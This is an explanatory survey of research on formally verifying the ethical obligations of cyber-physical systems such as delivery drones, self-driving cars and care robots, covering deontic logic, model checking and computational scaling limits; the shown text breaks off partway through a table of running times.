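# Scalability Limits of Formally Verifying Ethical Obligations in Cyber-Physical Systems

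## Ethical obligations, cyber-physical systems and formal verification

A cyber-physical system uses software to sense and control physical processes. Examples include self-driving cars, delivery drones and care robots. Formal verification uses mathematical proof, mostly automated, to establish that a design meets its specification. For cyber-physical systems, the specification has usually covered safety and performance, such as whether a car avoids collisions or a robot arm reaches its target. Since about 2020, a few researchers, notably Colin Shea-Blymyer and Houssam Abbas at Oregon State University, have tried to extend formal verification to a machine's ethical, social and legal obligations.

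Abbas explained the appeal of formal verification in Oregon State University's *‘Moral’ machines* (2025). Testing lets an engineer say that a system seems to work, but Abbas wants proof that it is correct. His example is a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital. It should arrive quickly, because the delivery may save a life, while keeping the risk to people on the ground low.

Now suppose that a playground lies close to the straight line between the depot and the hospital. The short route passes beside the playground, and a crosswind sometimes pushes the drone over it. The long route stays well clear of the playground, but a headwind often forces the drone back to the depot for another attempt. Delivering quickly now conflicts with avoiding the playground.

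### Mission and obligation

The drone was built to get the package to the hospital, and that task is its mission. Engineers usually encode a mission as a goal formula or as a reward, a number that a planner or learning algorithm tries to maximise. An obligation is a constraint on how the system accomplishes the mission, and the system can violate it. "Do not fly over the playground" doesn't specify a destination, so a drone that sits in the depot all day satisfies this obligation without delivering the package.

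Many engineers encode an ethical obligation as a penalty in the reward. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give a case where this becomes awkward. A home-care robot has to remind a person to take medication, help with the shower and make breakfast. A reward for finishing quickly is easy to write, but people expect breakfast to follow the shower on most days, and medication to follow breakfast every day except fasting days, and the person may linger over her coffee. Finding numbers that strike this balance is error-prone, and the finished numbers are hard to interpret. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, also raise the problem of interpretation, since an engineer who lowers one weight in a cost function generally can't tell from the number how the behaviour will change qualitatively.

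By contrast, David Abel and colleagues argued that standard reinforcement learning (training by reward) could handle ethical dilemmas without modification. In response, Makarova and Abbas cite later results, some by members of the same group, showing that no single numerical reward can capture certain common goals.

The line between mission and obligation is not sharp, though. Abbas himself holds that safety always presupposes an ethical code, since braking is right only because preventing injury is right. An operator could also make "no flight over people" part of the drone's mission. For verification, where the designer draws the line matters less than writing the two parts down separately, so that one can be checked without the other.

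### "Will", "can", "sees to it that" and "ought to"

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas separate four statements about a car changing lanes that ordinary speech runs together. Here they are for the drone:

- The drone *will* avoid the playground. This is about what happens, and a lucky gust may be the whole explanation.
- The drone *can* avoid the playground. It has the ability, which it may or may not use.
- The drone *sees to it that* it avoids the playground. Its action rules out the playground whatever the wind does.
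- The drone *ought to* avoid the playground. It may still fail, by choice or because it has no way to comply.

No two of these statements are equivalent. A drone that gets past the playground by luck satisfies the first statement but not the third. Logicians call a logic built around the third phrase a stit logic, short for "sees to it that". The verification work in Oregon started from a stit logic called Dominance Act Utilitarianism, which derives what an agent ought to do from what its best actions guarantee.

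### Why a logic of necessity fails

Engineers already specify behaviour in temporal logics, which are mature languages descended from the logic of necessity and possibility. In that logic, □p means that p holds in every accessible world. In linear temporal logic, the accessible worlds are the later moments of a run, so □p means "always p". The formula □avoid therefore means that the drone always avoids the playground, not that it ought to.

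If something is necessarily true, it is true, so □p implies p. Read as a principle about duties, this means that every obligatory thing happens, which is absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) pairs it with an equally false principle, that whatever happens is permissible. *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* (Shea-Blymyer, 2021) uses the example of a stop sign. If the car stops in all accessible worlds, there is no accessible world in which it runs the sign, yet cars with failed brakes do run signs. The logic also can't guide what the car should do next, because "□p and not p" is a contradiction, and a contradiction implies anything. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) treats what an agent should do after breaking a primary duty as a major question.

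In practice, an engineer might write "always not over the playground" as a requirement in temporal logic, run the check, and treat a failed check as a violation. This works for a single, simple prohibition. But the "ought" is then recorded only in her project documents, not in the formula, so the computer cannot work out what follows from the duty or whether it conflicts with another.

 Neufeld's work points the same way.

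In a TU Wien dissertation, Neufeld argues that learning agents constrained by linear temporal logic still fall short of complying with norms because of the logic's limits. Neufeld nevertheless gives a method for translating the constraints of certain normative systems into that logic.

Deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, has a separate operator for "ought". Georg von Wright established it as a branch of symbolic logic in 1951. Stig Kanger and Alan Anderson independently proposed defining obligation with the necessity operator □ instead. They added a constant d, "all normative demands are met", and defined "p is obligatory" as □(d → p): necessarily, if all demands are met, then p. This recovers every theorem of standard deontic logic, but it may not explain obligation, since d seems to contain the notion of a demand that it should define. Plain necessity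 cannot serve as "ought", but the failure is fairly narrow, since a logic of necessity lacks only a normative ingredient, which must come from outside.

### Duties that apply after a breach

A contrary-to-duty obligation applies once an agent has broken another duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* (2022) gives everyday examples: if you have hurt your friend, you should apologise; if you return the books late, you must pay a fine. For the drone, the rule might be that if it is over the playground, it ought to leave at once.

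Machines need rules for what to do after they break a primary duty, because they often break one. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, had a simulated robot arm push a cube across a grid whose centre cell was off limits. One rule required the arm to keep the cube out of the centre, and to move it out if it was in. Their most compliant agent discarded every action that it predicted would break the law, but some part of the cube still entered the forbidden cell in about 35 percent of runs.

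These rules are surprisingly hard to formalise. Roderick Chisholm showed this in 1963 with a story about a man who ought to help his neighbours, and the drone can stand in for him:

1. The drone ought to avoid the playground.
2. It ought to be that, if the drone avoids the playground, it keeps its siren off.
3. If the drone does not avoid the playground, it ought to sound its siren.
4. The drone does not avoid the playground.

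The four sentences describe nothing strange, but in standard deontic logic the first two yield a duty to keep the siren off, and the last two yield a duty to sound it. An axiom of that logic forbids conflicting duties, so the sentences contradict one another. Rewriting the second and third sentences in the same logical form removes the contradiction but makes one of the four follow from another, although all four are independent in plain English.

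The usual repair treats "if p, then it ought to be that q" as a basic form, true when q holds in all the best situations where p holds. Dominance Act Utilitarianism includes this kind of conditional obligation. Logicians still disagree about when the secondary duty takes effect. If it took effect just because the drone is going to cross the playground, a drone that could still turn away would already have a duty to cross with its siren on. Many logicians therefore hold that the secondary duty takes effect only once nobody can prevent the breach.

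### A model small enough to check by hand

To check a system, a computer needs a model of it. The simplest kind is a finite automaton, a finite set of states with arrows for the possible moves between them. The drone's automaton has three states: *depot*, *playground* and *hospital*. At the depot, the drone has two actions, taking the short route or the long route. The short route leads to the hospital or the playground. The long route leads to the hospital, back to the depot or, rarely, to the playground. From the playground, the drone flies to the hospital, where it stays.

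CTL\* is a temporal logic for such branching futures. Its formulas combine "always", "eventually" and "next" along a single path with "on every path" and "on some path". A model-checking algorithm decides whether every behaviour of a finite model satisfies a formula. To check "on some path, the drone eventually flies over the playground", the algorithm marks the playground state, then marks every state with an arrow into a marked state, and repeats until nothing changes. It marks the depot in the first round, so the formula holds there. The formula "on every path, the drone eventually reaches the hospital" fails because the drone could keep taking the long route and turning back to the depot forever.

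That failure is technically correct but silly in practice, which is one reason to add probabilities. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given an action, and a reward for entering each state. In this example, the short route ends at the hospital with probability 0.8 and over the playground with probability 0.2. The long route ends at the hospital with probability 0.49, over the playground with probability 0.01 and back at the depot with probability 0.5. A policy is a rule that picks one action in each state. The drone has only two policies, "always short" and "always long". Fixing either one leaves a Markov chain, a model with random transitions but no choices.

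PCTL, or Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic, states bounds on the probability of events over time. Suppose that the requirement is "with probability at most 0.05, the drone eventually flies over the playground". Under "always short" the probability is 0.2, and the policy fails. Under "always long", call the probability x. The drone crosses the playground on this attempt with probability 0.01, or returns to the depot with probability 0.5 and faces the same odds again:

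$$x = 0.01 + 0.5x, \quad \text{so} \quad x = 0.02.$$

The long policy passes. By the same method, the probability y that the drone reaches the hospital satisfies y = 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.5y, which gives y = 1 because the drone turns back forever with probability zero.

Makarova and Abbas concede that bounds such as 0.05 may look arbitrary, but reply that in engineering they often come from component failure rates and a broader argument about acceptable risk. The precision is still useful. With a 2 percent risk of a crossing on each flight, twenty test flights on the long route would show no crossing about two times in three, so a clean record of that length could hardly distinguish that risk from none.

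### Having an obligation and meeting it

So far the check concerns the drone's behaviour. Whether the drone has an obligation is a separate question, and people easily confuse the two. *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2022) introduced Expected Act Utilitarianism, a probabilistic logic in which an agent has an obligation to do something if all its actions with the highest expected utility guarantee that it does so. The agent meets the obligation if it actually does it.

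The drone receives a reward of 10 for arriving at the hospital and a penalty c for entering the playground, both multiplied by 0.9 for each step of delay. The expected total from the depot is then 8.82 − 0.18c for the short policy and about 8.17 − 0.016c for the long one. The totals are equal at c = 4, and the long policy has the higher total when c is larger.

| | Always short | Always long |
|---|---|---|
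| Probability of crossing the playground | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Expected reward, no penalty (c = 0) | 8.82 | 8.17 |
| Expected reward, penalty c = 10 | 7.02 | 8.00 |

With a penalty of 10, the long policy is best and keeps the risk below 0.05, so the drone has the obligation. If faulty training makes it fly the short route, it still has the obligation but violates it. With no penalty, the short policy is best and the drone has no such obligation, even if a default setting sends it on the long route. The 2021 model checker determines only whether the system has the obligation, not whether it fulfills it. A later paper by Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, addresses this gap with tools for finding where a policy conflicts with a duty and changing the policy to remove the conflict.

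Tightening the bound to 0.01 removes the obligation under any penalty, because neither policy can achieve it. This reflects the principle that "ought implies can", which most deontic logics accept. Shea-Blymyer counts a version of it as a flaw in Dominance Act Utilitarianism, since people reason sensibly about norms they cannot meet.

The drone's duty also depends heavily on the numbers, since lowering the penalty from 10 to 3 removes it even though nothing about children or biohazards has changed. Makarova and Abbas handle this by distinguishing an explicit reward for the mission from an implicit reward that underlies the duty. The designer then looks for the policy that earns the most mission reward among those that satisfy the duty's formula. For the drone, that policy is the long route, which gives up about 0.65 of mission reward. Outside the Oregon work, Cignarale (2026) also derives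 duties from expected value in *From Actions to Obligations*, using a separate logic for several agents with incomplete information.

### From three states to many

A real drone has a continuous position and speed, a battery, a camera that relies on learned software, and other aircraft around it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas model several agents as the product of their automata, with one joint state for every combination of individual states. The number of states in a model grows exponentially as an engineer adds components, variables or agents, which is called state explosion. Ten drones with three states each have 59,049 joint states, and twenty have about 3.5 billion.

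The probabilities in the example are also made up. For a real drone, someone would have to estimate them from flights, so even a fully formal proof would depend on data. How much harder does it become to guarantee that a system meets its obligations as the system grows, and how much of the proof can data replace?

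## The case for proving obligations on a model before deployment

Engineers who want proof before deployment point out that a test shows only one way events can unfold, while a model checker covers every way the model allows. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes an experiment in which Winfield's group had programmed a small wheeled robot to head off other robots, which stood in for people, before they drove into a hole. With two of these stand-ins in danger, the robot saved at least one in about 58 percent of runs and both in 9 percent. The results depended on noise and on which robot happened to move first. These percentages don't show whether the robot ever abandons a person it could have saved, because a bad choice in an untried situation wouldn't change them.

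Ethical obligations make this gap worse, because many of them matter mainly in emergencies. An unmanned aircraft may fly for years before its brakes fail while a member of staff is standing beside the runway. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues argue in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* that regulators certifying software could demand evidence about its conduct that no pilot can supply, because software is much easier to inspect than a person. Regulators have to assume that a civilian pilot doesn't intend murder and will break the rules of the air to save a life, since nobody can work out in advance what a person will do.

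Supporters of this approach also value the process of turning rules into formulas. A rule in ordinary language can have two meanings without anyone noticing, but whoever formalizes it has to pick one. The consequences of the rules can then be calculated, including those that the people who wrote them never wanted.

### What "ought" means in Dominance Act Utilitarianism

The philosopher John Horty developed Dominance Act Utilitarianism (DAU). Shea-Blymyer and Abbas chose it because it can express all four kinds of statement, from "will" to "ought to", and because it derives duties from numerical values, which many controllers already maximise.

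This logic models time as a tree whose branching points are called moments. A history is one complete, infinite path through the tree. At each moment, the agent has a finite set of actions. An action rules out some histories but usually leaves several open, so Horty identifies an action with the set of histories that remain possible after it. The agent sees to it that A if A holds in all of those histories. A stricter "deliberative" version also requires that A could have failed to hold at that moment, so that a drone doesn't count as seeing to it that the sun rises.

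Each history has a value. One action dominates another if, whatever the other agents do, every history it leaves open is worth at least as much as every history the other leaves open, and the reverse is not true. The optimal actions are those that no action dominates. An agent ought to see to it that A when every optimal action guarantees A:

$$\odot[\alpha\ cstit: A]\ \text{ holds at moment } m \iff K \subseteq |A|_m \ \text{ for every } K \in Optimal^m_\alpha$$

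Here α is the agent, K is an action, and |A|ₘ is the set of histories through m in which A is true. The agent may see to it that A if it is not obligated to see to it that A is false.

"Whatever the other agents do" means that actions are compared separately in each case. Suppose a second aircraft may or may not be in the air. If it is absent, flying high is worth 4 and flying low is worth 3. If it is present, they are worth 2 and 1. Flying high dominates because it is better in both cases, even though flying low with the second aircraft absent (3) is worth more than flying high with it present (2).

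For a fuller example, suppose a hill now shelters the hospital drone's long route, so the drone never strays over the playground when it flies that way. Suppose also that the drone has a siren, which it can use on the short route and leaves off on the long one. The values of its histories are as follows.

| Action | Drone stays clear of the playground | Drone crosses the playground |
|---|---|---|
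| Long route | 7 or 8 | impossible |
| Short route, siren on | 6 | 5 |
| Short route, siren off | 6 | 1 |

The worst history on the long route is worth 7, and the best on the short route is worth 6. The long route therefore dominates both alternatives and is the only optimal action. Every history on it avoids the playground, so the drone ought to avoid the playground.

For a conditional obligation, the logic compares only the histories in which the condition holds. If the condition is that the drone crosses the playground, the long route is excluded because it has no such history. A crossing is worth 5 with the siren on and 1 with it off, so if the drone crosses, it ought to sound its siren. The duty not to cross still holds, and all four of Chisholm's sentences can be true together. Shea-Blymyer gets the same result for the rule that a holiday cottage must have no fence, but if it has one,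 the fence must be white. Assigning 9 to no fence, 8 to a white fence and 7 to any other fence produces both duties without a contradiction.

However, the drone's duty to avoid the playground is fragile. If the value of a clear run on the short route rises from 6 to 7.5, the short route at its best beats the long route at its worst. No action then dominates another, so all three are optimal and the duty disappears. This happens even if clear runs are extremely rare, because dominance does not depend on probability. Without the sheltering hill, no action guarantees avoidance, so no choice of values could create the duty. Expected Act Utilitarianism, which is probabilistic, deals with both problems.

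Duties in DAU also change as events unfold. In an example from Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, a car stuck behind a slower one can stay in its lane or overtake on the wrong side of the road. The designer assigns every history in which the car stays a higher value than any in which it overtakes, which creates a duty to stay. If the car pulls out anyway, the best remaining histories are those in which it returns to its lane, so the same values create a duty to return without any extra rule.

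Intuition is a poor guide to how obligations carry over from one moment to the next. An agent that ought now to ensure that p holds at the next moment may no longer have that obligation when the moment arrives, even though it seems obvious that it would. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give a counterexample in which the agent first takes a suboptimal action and arrives at a moment whose best histories no longer include p. They prove that the obligation does carry over if the agent acts optimally.

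### The checking algorithm

A tree of endless histories is too large for a computer to store, so Shea-Blymyer and Abbas generate it from a finite automaton. Each transition has a weight, and a fixed rule combines the weights along an execution into its value. The algorithm decides whether the automaton has a given obligation in its starting state.

1. It isolates each first action. For every action available at the start, it builds a version of the automaton in which that action is the only possible first move. After that move, the original automaton takes over, so if the system returns to its starting state, all its actions are available again.
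2. It computes the lowest and highest value of any execution of each version.
3. It discards every action whose highest value lies below the lowest value of some other action.
4. It runs an ordinary model checker on each version that remains, to decide whether every execution satisfies the formula. A single failure means that the system does not have the obligation.

For the sheltered drone, the second step gives intervals of 7 to 8 for the long route, 5 to 6 for the short route with the siren and 1 to 6 without it. The third step discards both short options. The fourth confirms that the long route always avoids the playground, and the algorithm returns "true".

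The second step is the least obvious because it concerns infinitely many executions of infinite length. The solution depends on how the weights along an execution combine into its value. If the weight of a transition is the time to collision at that point, and the value of an execution is its smallest weight, the computer need only examine the finitely many simple loops in the automaton and the paths that lead into them. This is enough because every infinite execution of a finite automaton enters at least one loop, and for any complicated execution there is a simple one of this form with the same value. If the value is instead a discounted sum, as in the drone's original reward, the algorithm treats the automaton as a kind of Markov decision process. It finds the highest value with value iteration, a standard method, and the lowest by reversing the sign of every weight and running value iteration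 again.

For a conditional obligation, the algorithm first unrolls the automaton up to a fixed horizon and keeps only the executions that meet the condition. The work this takes can grow exponentially with the length of the horizon.

The interval test is exact for a single agent in an unpredictable world, but with a second decision-maker it can miss a case of dominance. In the example of the two aircraft, flying high has the interval 2 to 4 and flying low has the interval 1 to 3. Because these overlap, comparing intervals alone would keep both options, even though flying high is better whatever the other aircraft does.

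### Why one car cannot promise never to collide

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried their checker on a published controller that steers a car as it merges onto a highway, cruises and takes an exit. Its designer, Alain Girault, had shown that no collision can occur if every car uses it, and that each car either completes its manoeuvre or safely abandons it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas redrew the controller as an automaton small enough to fit in one diagram. Because another driver may drive recklessly, they added a transition to a collision state from every state except when the car has given up trying to enter the highway.

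The car's missions passed their checks, which showed that it can get onto the highway, can reach the exit lane within four time steps, and has at least one possible future in which it never crashes.

The obvious obligation, to see to it that the car never collides, failed in every state except the one for abandoned entries. Every action left open some history in which another car hit this one, so no optimal action guaranteed safety. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas then tried a much weaker duty: on the condition that no collision ever happens, the car ought to see to it that no collision ever happens. This duty failed in the same states, even though it sounds like a tautology, because the condition affects only which histories the algorithm compares to find the best actions. Those actions must still guarantee the outcome by themselves, and none did. Even a duty not to collide in the next step failed.

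The failure reflects how DAU defines a duty. An agent has a duty only to do what it can ensure regardless of what others do. Avoiding collisions on a highway takes at least two drivers, so it is a task for the group. Girault's theorem fits this reading because it guarantees safety only when all the cars cooperate. This is a problem for certifying cars one at a time. A manufacturer may write "the car ought never to collide" into a specification, but in DAU no car on a road with other drivers could have that duty.

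In a second version of the automaton, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas represented another car, β, through its possible actions. The first car chooses between a civil merge, after which it always yields, and an uncivil one, after which it may refuse to. Most transitions to the collision state disappear because β normally drives to avoid a crash. The remaining one happens only if the first car doesn't yield and β is determinedly aggressive.

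The duty never to collide still fails from the start. It holds only trivially in the many states that no longer have a path to a collision. At the highway entry, next to the remaining danger, the duty not to collide in the next step now holds nontrivially, because Shea-Blymyer and Abbas weighted yielding so heavily that it is the only optimal action. If the weights instead make refusing to yield optimal, that duty no longer holds and the car is permitted to drive aggressively.

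In the first version, a car may leave the highway early from any state in which it can reach the exit in time. In the second, which uses the cautious weights, the car loses that permission once civil cruising becomes the optimal action. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call this an ethically difficult position, because requiring defensive driving rules out an early exit that an ambulance might need. A test drive would be unlikely to reveal the conflict, but the checker found it without a road test.

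The new duty at the highway entrance, though, depends on the weight the modeller gives to yielding and on the modeller's assumption that β crashes only when both cars are stubborn. The proof is valid for the automaton, but a designer has to defend that assumption on other grounds.

### What formalisation exposed in a set of driving rules

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a proposal from Mobileye, Intel's driving-technology division, for rules that would lead to zero accidents if every car followed them. It permits assertive but not aggressive driving. The proposal describes the motion of cars with differential equations, but its six rules are short English sentences. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translated four of them into DAU. They judged the other two too vague to formalise. One is to take care where visibility is limited, and the other is to avoid an accident if the car can do so without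 causing another.

The rule "Do not hit someone from behind" has two readings. It may mean that the car ought to ensure that no rear-end collision happens, a duty that lapses once a collision is inevitable. Or it may mean that the car ought to refrain from deliberately causing one, a duty that still holds when a collision is inevitable but is then trivially met. The choice matters in practice because, over a long stretch of driving, hardly any action guarantees that no collision will follow. A car would therefore break the rule constantly on the first reading. On the second, it can comply by taking any optimal action that leaves a safe future possible, and a faster low-level controller can handle the rest.

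The rule "Right-of-way is given, not taken" forbids taking right-of-way but doesn't require anyone to give it, so cars that all wait at a crossroads forever would satisfy it. The natural formula for the rule also has an unreasonable consequence. Suppose that each car ought to see to it that it doesn't proceed unless all the others have given way. A car that slides on a wet road can't help proceeding, so the formula can be satisfied only if all the others give way. The sliding car would then have a duty to make them do so.

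Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore split the rule in two. Each car ought to see to it that it doesn't proceed without the right of way, and the cars as a group ought to give the right of way to someone. This repair is incomplete because "if the car has no right of way, it doesn't proceed" is logically equivalent to "the car has the right of way or doesn't proceed". If the car can't avoid proceeding, the theorem that exposed the first problem yields a duty to see to it that the car has the right of way. Formalising the rule revealed the problem, but the new formula needed to be checked as carefully as the old one.

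The sixth rule lets a car change lanes without waiting for a perfect gap. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas express this assertiveness as a permission. A car that wants to change lanes may refrain from deliberately waiting until the other car lets it in, but it doesn't have to. When they checked a version of this permission on the first highway automaton, it passed only because that car always waits, whatever it does, so its waiting never counts as deliberate. A model checker can therefore return "true" without confirming what the engineer wanted to verify.

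Their most serious finding concerns accidents between other cars. Under RSS, an autonomous car is responsible only for potential accidents between itself and others. Everyday experience suggests a wider responsibility. A driver who brakes again and again may make the car behind do the same, until a third car runs into it. Take an accident between two other cars that this car could help to bring about. The derivation then runs as follows:

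1. The car refrains from facilitating the accident if it deliberately sees to it that it does not facilitate it.
2. RSS allows the car to refrain from refraining, since other people's accidents are not its concern.
3. In stit logic, refraining from refraining from something is equivalent to doing it.
4. So RSS allows the car to facilitate the accident.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas conclude that RSS needs refinement to cover longer chains of interaction. The third step is a theorem, so a defender of RSS would have to dispute the translation. There are grounds for doing so, because in this logic, seeing to it that an accident happens means guaranteeing it, while a driver who brakes repeatedly makes an accident more likely without guaranteeing it. The derivation therefore covers only cases in which the car's action makes the crash certain, and "facilitate" is a looser word. The rule about avoiding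 accidents where possible, read broadly, might also forbid such conduct, but it is one of the two rules that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas left out as too vague. Mobileye can still use the derivation to identify exactly which sentence to clarify, which it could not do with a vague worry about selfish driving.

### Proving the decisions and leaving out the physics

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas deliberately left equations of motion out of both the highway automaton and the RSS formulas to address the problem of scale. Self-driving cars usually have a logical planner that decides what to do next, such as "change lanes" or "turn right", and a lower-level motion planner that carries out the decision. The logical planner has few options and no continuous variables. Obligations concern its decisions, so the proof can focus on that planner and leave steering angles to control engineers.

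Researchers at the University of Liverpool, including Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, had already developed the same idea for agent programs. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017) describes the usual architecture. Reactive components handle fast interaction with the environment, and a "rational agent" makes the high-level choices. This puts both the decision-making and the responsibility for it in one component that an engineer can analyse. Such agents typically follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, in which the program holds explicit beliefs about the world and explicit goals, and selects plans from a library that a programmer has written.

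*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) argues for checking only this component. The requirement "nothing bad ever happens" covers every physical effect of every choice, typically an infinite set. The researchers replace it with "the agent always believes that nothing bad happens" and check the finite set of choices that the agent makes given its beliefs. The proof shows that the agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe. This standard has a good ethical precedent, since people also judge one another partly by what they knew when they acted. A separate analysis of the control system is still needed to establish what the agent's actions actually bring about.

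Dennis and colleagues applied the method to an unmanned aircraft. Its programmers supply ordinary plans that obey the rules of the air. If no plan is available or the available ones have failed, the agent requests more from an external planner, each with a list of the ethical concerns it might violate. The programmers also rank the concerns by severity. The agent prefers the plan whose worst violation is least severe. If two plans tie, it prefers the one with fewer violations at that rank.

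In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue towards a manned aircraft crossing ahead. Damage to the aircraft itself ranks as least grave, followed by damage to airport hardware, harm to people on the ground and, most grave, a collision with a manned aircraft, so the agent turns left.

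The computer check covered another scenario, in which an intruder flies head-on at the aircraft. The rules of the air require a right turn, but the intruder mirrors it. The planner then offers a left turn, an emergency landing and a return to base. Dennis and colleagues let the intruder appear or vanish at any point, so the model checker explored every order in which the plans could succeed or fail. It proved that whenever the agent's chosen plan violated some concern, every untried plan violated a concern at least as serious. The general result in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) is that the agent executes the most ethical plan available, but only "to the best of its beliefs".

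The Liverpool group's checker complements Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's work in Oregon. The Oregon checker determines whether a system has a duty, but not whether it complies. The Liverpool checker takes the ranking of concerns as given and tests the program's compliance. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas redrew Girault's controller by hand, and a mistake in the redrawing could have invalidated the proof. The Liverpool method removes that risk for the agent's code by using a tool called AJPF to execute the actual program along every possible path.

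Neither method can detect a bad ranking. The printed program listing for the brake-failure scenario reverses the order of the ranks given in the paper's text. An agent that followed the listing would give the lowest priority to avoiding a collision with the manned aircraft and would continue straight on. A check that the agent obeys its ranking would pass with either order.

Isolating the decisions also narrows what the proof establishes. When Dennis and colleagues returned to the robot and the hole, they needed a finite world, so they replaced the laboratory floor with a five-by-five grid. The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It couldn't prove that no person ever fell into the hole, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and the person. It did prove that a person did not fall if the robot believed that the person was in danger and that it had a clear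 path to them. In a probabilistic check of the same program, one of the two people never fell, while the other fell about 72 percent of the time. Dennis and colleagues attributed the difference from the physical experiment mainly to the crudeness of the grid, on which the robot could reach any square in a single step.

They then removed the grid and checked the ethical component by itself. This component predicts the outcome of each available action and filters out the worse ones. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes, such as a person in the hole or a robot in a collision. Each action has 16 possible combinations, and the model checker covered all 65,536 cases for the four actions together. It proved, for example, that the component selects an action that puts a person in the hole only if every other action would do so too. No set of trials with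 robots could be this complete. But the proof applies to predicted outcomes, so a component with a poor simulator would still rank the actions correctly, but using wrong predictions. The component also looks only one action ahead, so it can steer the robot into a position where every next action is bad.

### Sizes and running times

Two more recent projects apply standard automated tools to deontic logic. In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (2025), Ghosh and Smith modelled an unmanned aircraft that has to taxi round obstacles and take off. They labelled each action as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and an algorithm deleted every transition that involved a forbidden action. They then used the model checker NuSMV to check properties of the remaining model, such as whether some path leads to take-off. That check took about 60 milliseconds with 3 obstacles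 and about 74 milliseconds with 40.

Ghosh and Smith conclude that their method scales. The times are impressive, but each new obstacle only adds a piece to the model, whereas another aircraft with its own choices would multiply the number of states. Their questions also contain no "ought". Because the algorithm deletes forbidden moves before the check begins, the modelled aircraft can't break a rule, and the check can't show what the aircraft should do after breaking one. Their method is therefore closer to planning around prohibitions than to reasoning about duties.

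*Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics* (Priya and Rao, 2025, revised March 2026) covers two software systems rather than physical ones. COMPAS predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and the other system approves loans. Priya and Rao wrote ethical properties for each and used Z3, an automated solver, to check them against recorded decisions. COMPAS failed three of five properties, and the loan system failed two. Priya and Rao state that this is not full temporal model checking, which would explore every state a system can reach. Like a test, the result covers only the recorded cases.

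One of their formulas also shows how formalisation can go wrong. To forbid COMPAS from labelling people as likely reoffenders on the basis of race, they deny permission for "if the person is African-American, the system labels the person a reoffender". In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Under the paper's definitions, the formula therefore requires each person to be African-American and not to receive the label. No real population could satisfy this, so a failed check of the formula need not indicate discrimination. Writing a rule as a formula does force a choice of meaning, as supporters of formal proof argue, but the writer may not notice which meaning they have chosen.

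| Work | What the computer checked | Size | Time per property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennis and colleagues, unmanned aircraft | Whether the agent picks the least unethical plan | 54 states | 21 to 25 seconds |
| Dennis and colleagues, robot and hole | Whether the ethical component ranks outcomes correctly | 65,536 combinations of outcomes | not reported |
| Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, highway car | Whether the controller has an obligation | one small automaton | not reported |
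| Ghosh and Smith, aircraft take-off | Whether permitted paths exist | 3 to 40 obstacles, states not reported | 41 to 116 milliseconds |
| Priya and Rao, COMPAS and loans | Whether recorded decisions satisfy ethical properties | two datasets | not reported |

The times are hard to compare. AJPF probably needed more than 20 seconds for 54 states because it executes a real program through an interpreter, while NuSMV works on a bare description of states and transitions. Checking the actual code removes one source of error but is considerably slower. Dennis and colleagues left open how their approach to the aircraft would scale, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas published no measurements that would show how theirs does. All of these models are small because their designers kept only a few high-level decisions. A model of a planner that has to account for many other vehicles, each making its own decisions,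 would quickly become large.

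## Why the computation outgrows real systems

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas gave no running times for their highway checks, but they did prove an upper bound on the work. To decide whether an automaton has a plain obligation, one without conditions, their algorithm needs a number of steps that grows as

$$O\big(2\sigma(|T| + c + |T|\cdot 2^{|\varphi|})\big).$$

The O means that constant factors don't count, so the 2 at the front makes no difference. The rest breaks down as follows:

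- σ is the largest number of transitions leaving any one state. The algorithm examines every possible first action separately, and a state can't have more actions than outgoing transitions.
- |T| is the number of states and transitions in the automaton, which the algorithm copies once for each action.
- c is the cost of finding the lowest and highest value of any execution that begins with a particular action.
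- |φ| is the length of the temporal formula. Checking the formula can take time proportional to |T| · 2^|φ|.

People write these formulas by hand and most are short, so the exponent is usually small. "The car never collides" takes three symbols to write, and 2³ is 8. Deadlines are the main exception. "The car reaches the exit within four steps" becomes nested "next" operators, one for each step. If a controller acts ten times a second, a five-second deadline needs 50 of them, and 2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁵. An engineer can avoid this by building a step counter into the automaton, which multiplies the number of states by about 50 instead.

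Conditional obligations cost more. Their bound is

$$O\big(\sigma(|T| + \sigma^{\tau}|T|^2\cdot 2^{|B|} + \sigma^{\tau}c) + \sigma|T|\cdot 2^{|\varphi|}\big),$$

where B is the condition and τ is its horizon, the number of steps after which it is certain whether B holds. The last term is the familiar check of φ for each action. The new factor, σ^τ, counts the ways in which events can unfold up to the horizon. The algorithm builds a separate automaton for each way that satisfies the condition. It pays |T|² · 2^|B| to check the condition and c to find the extreme values. With five transitions at every step, the numbers grow like this:

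| Horizon τ | Executions (5^τ) | Time at one microsecond each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 625 | under a millisecond |
| 8 | 390,625 | 0.4 seconds |
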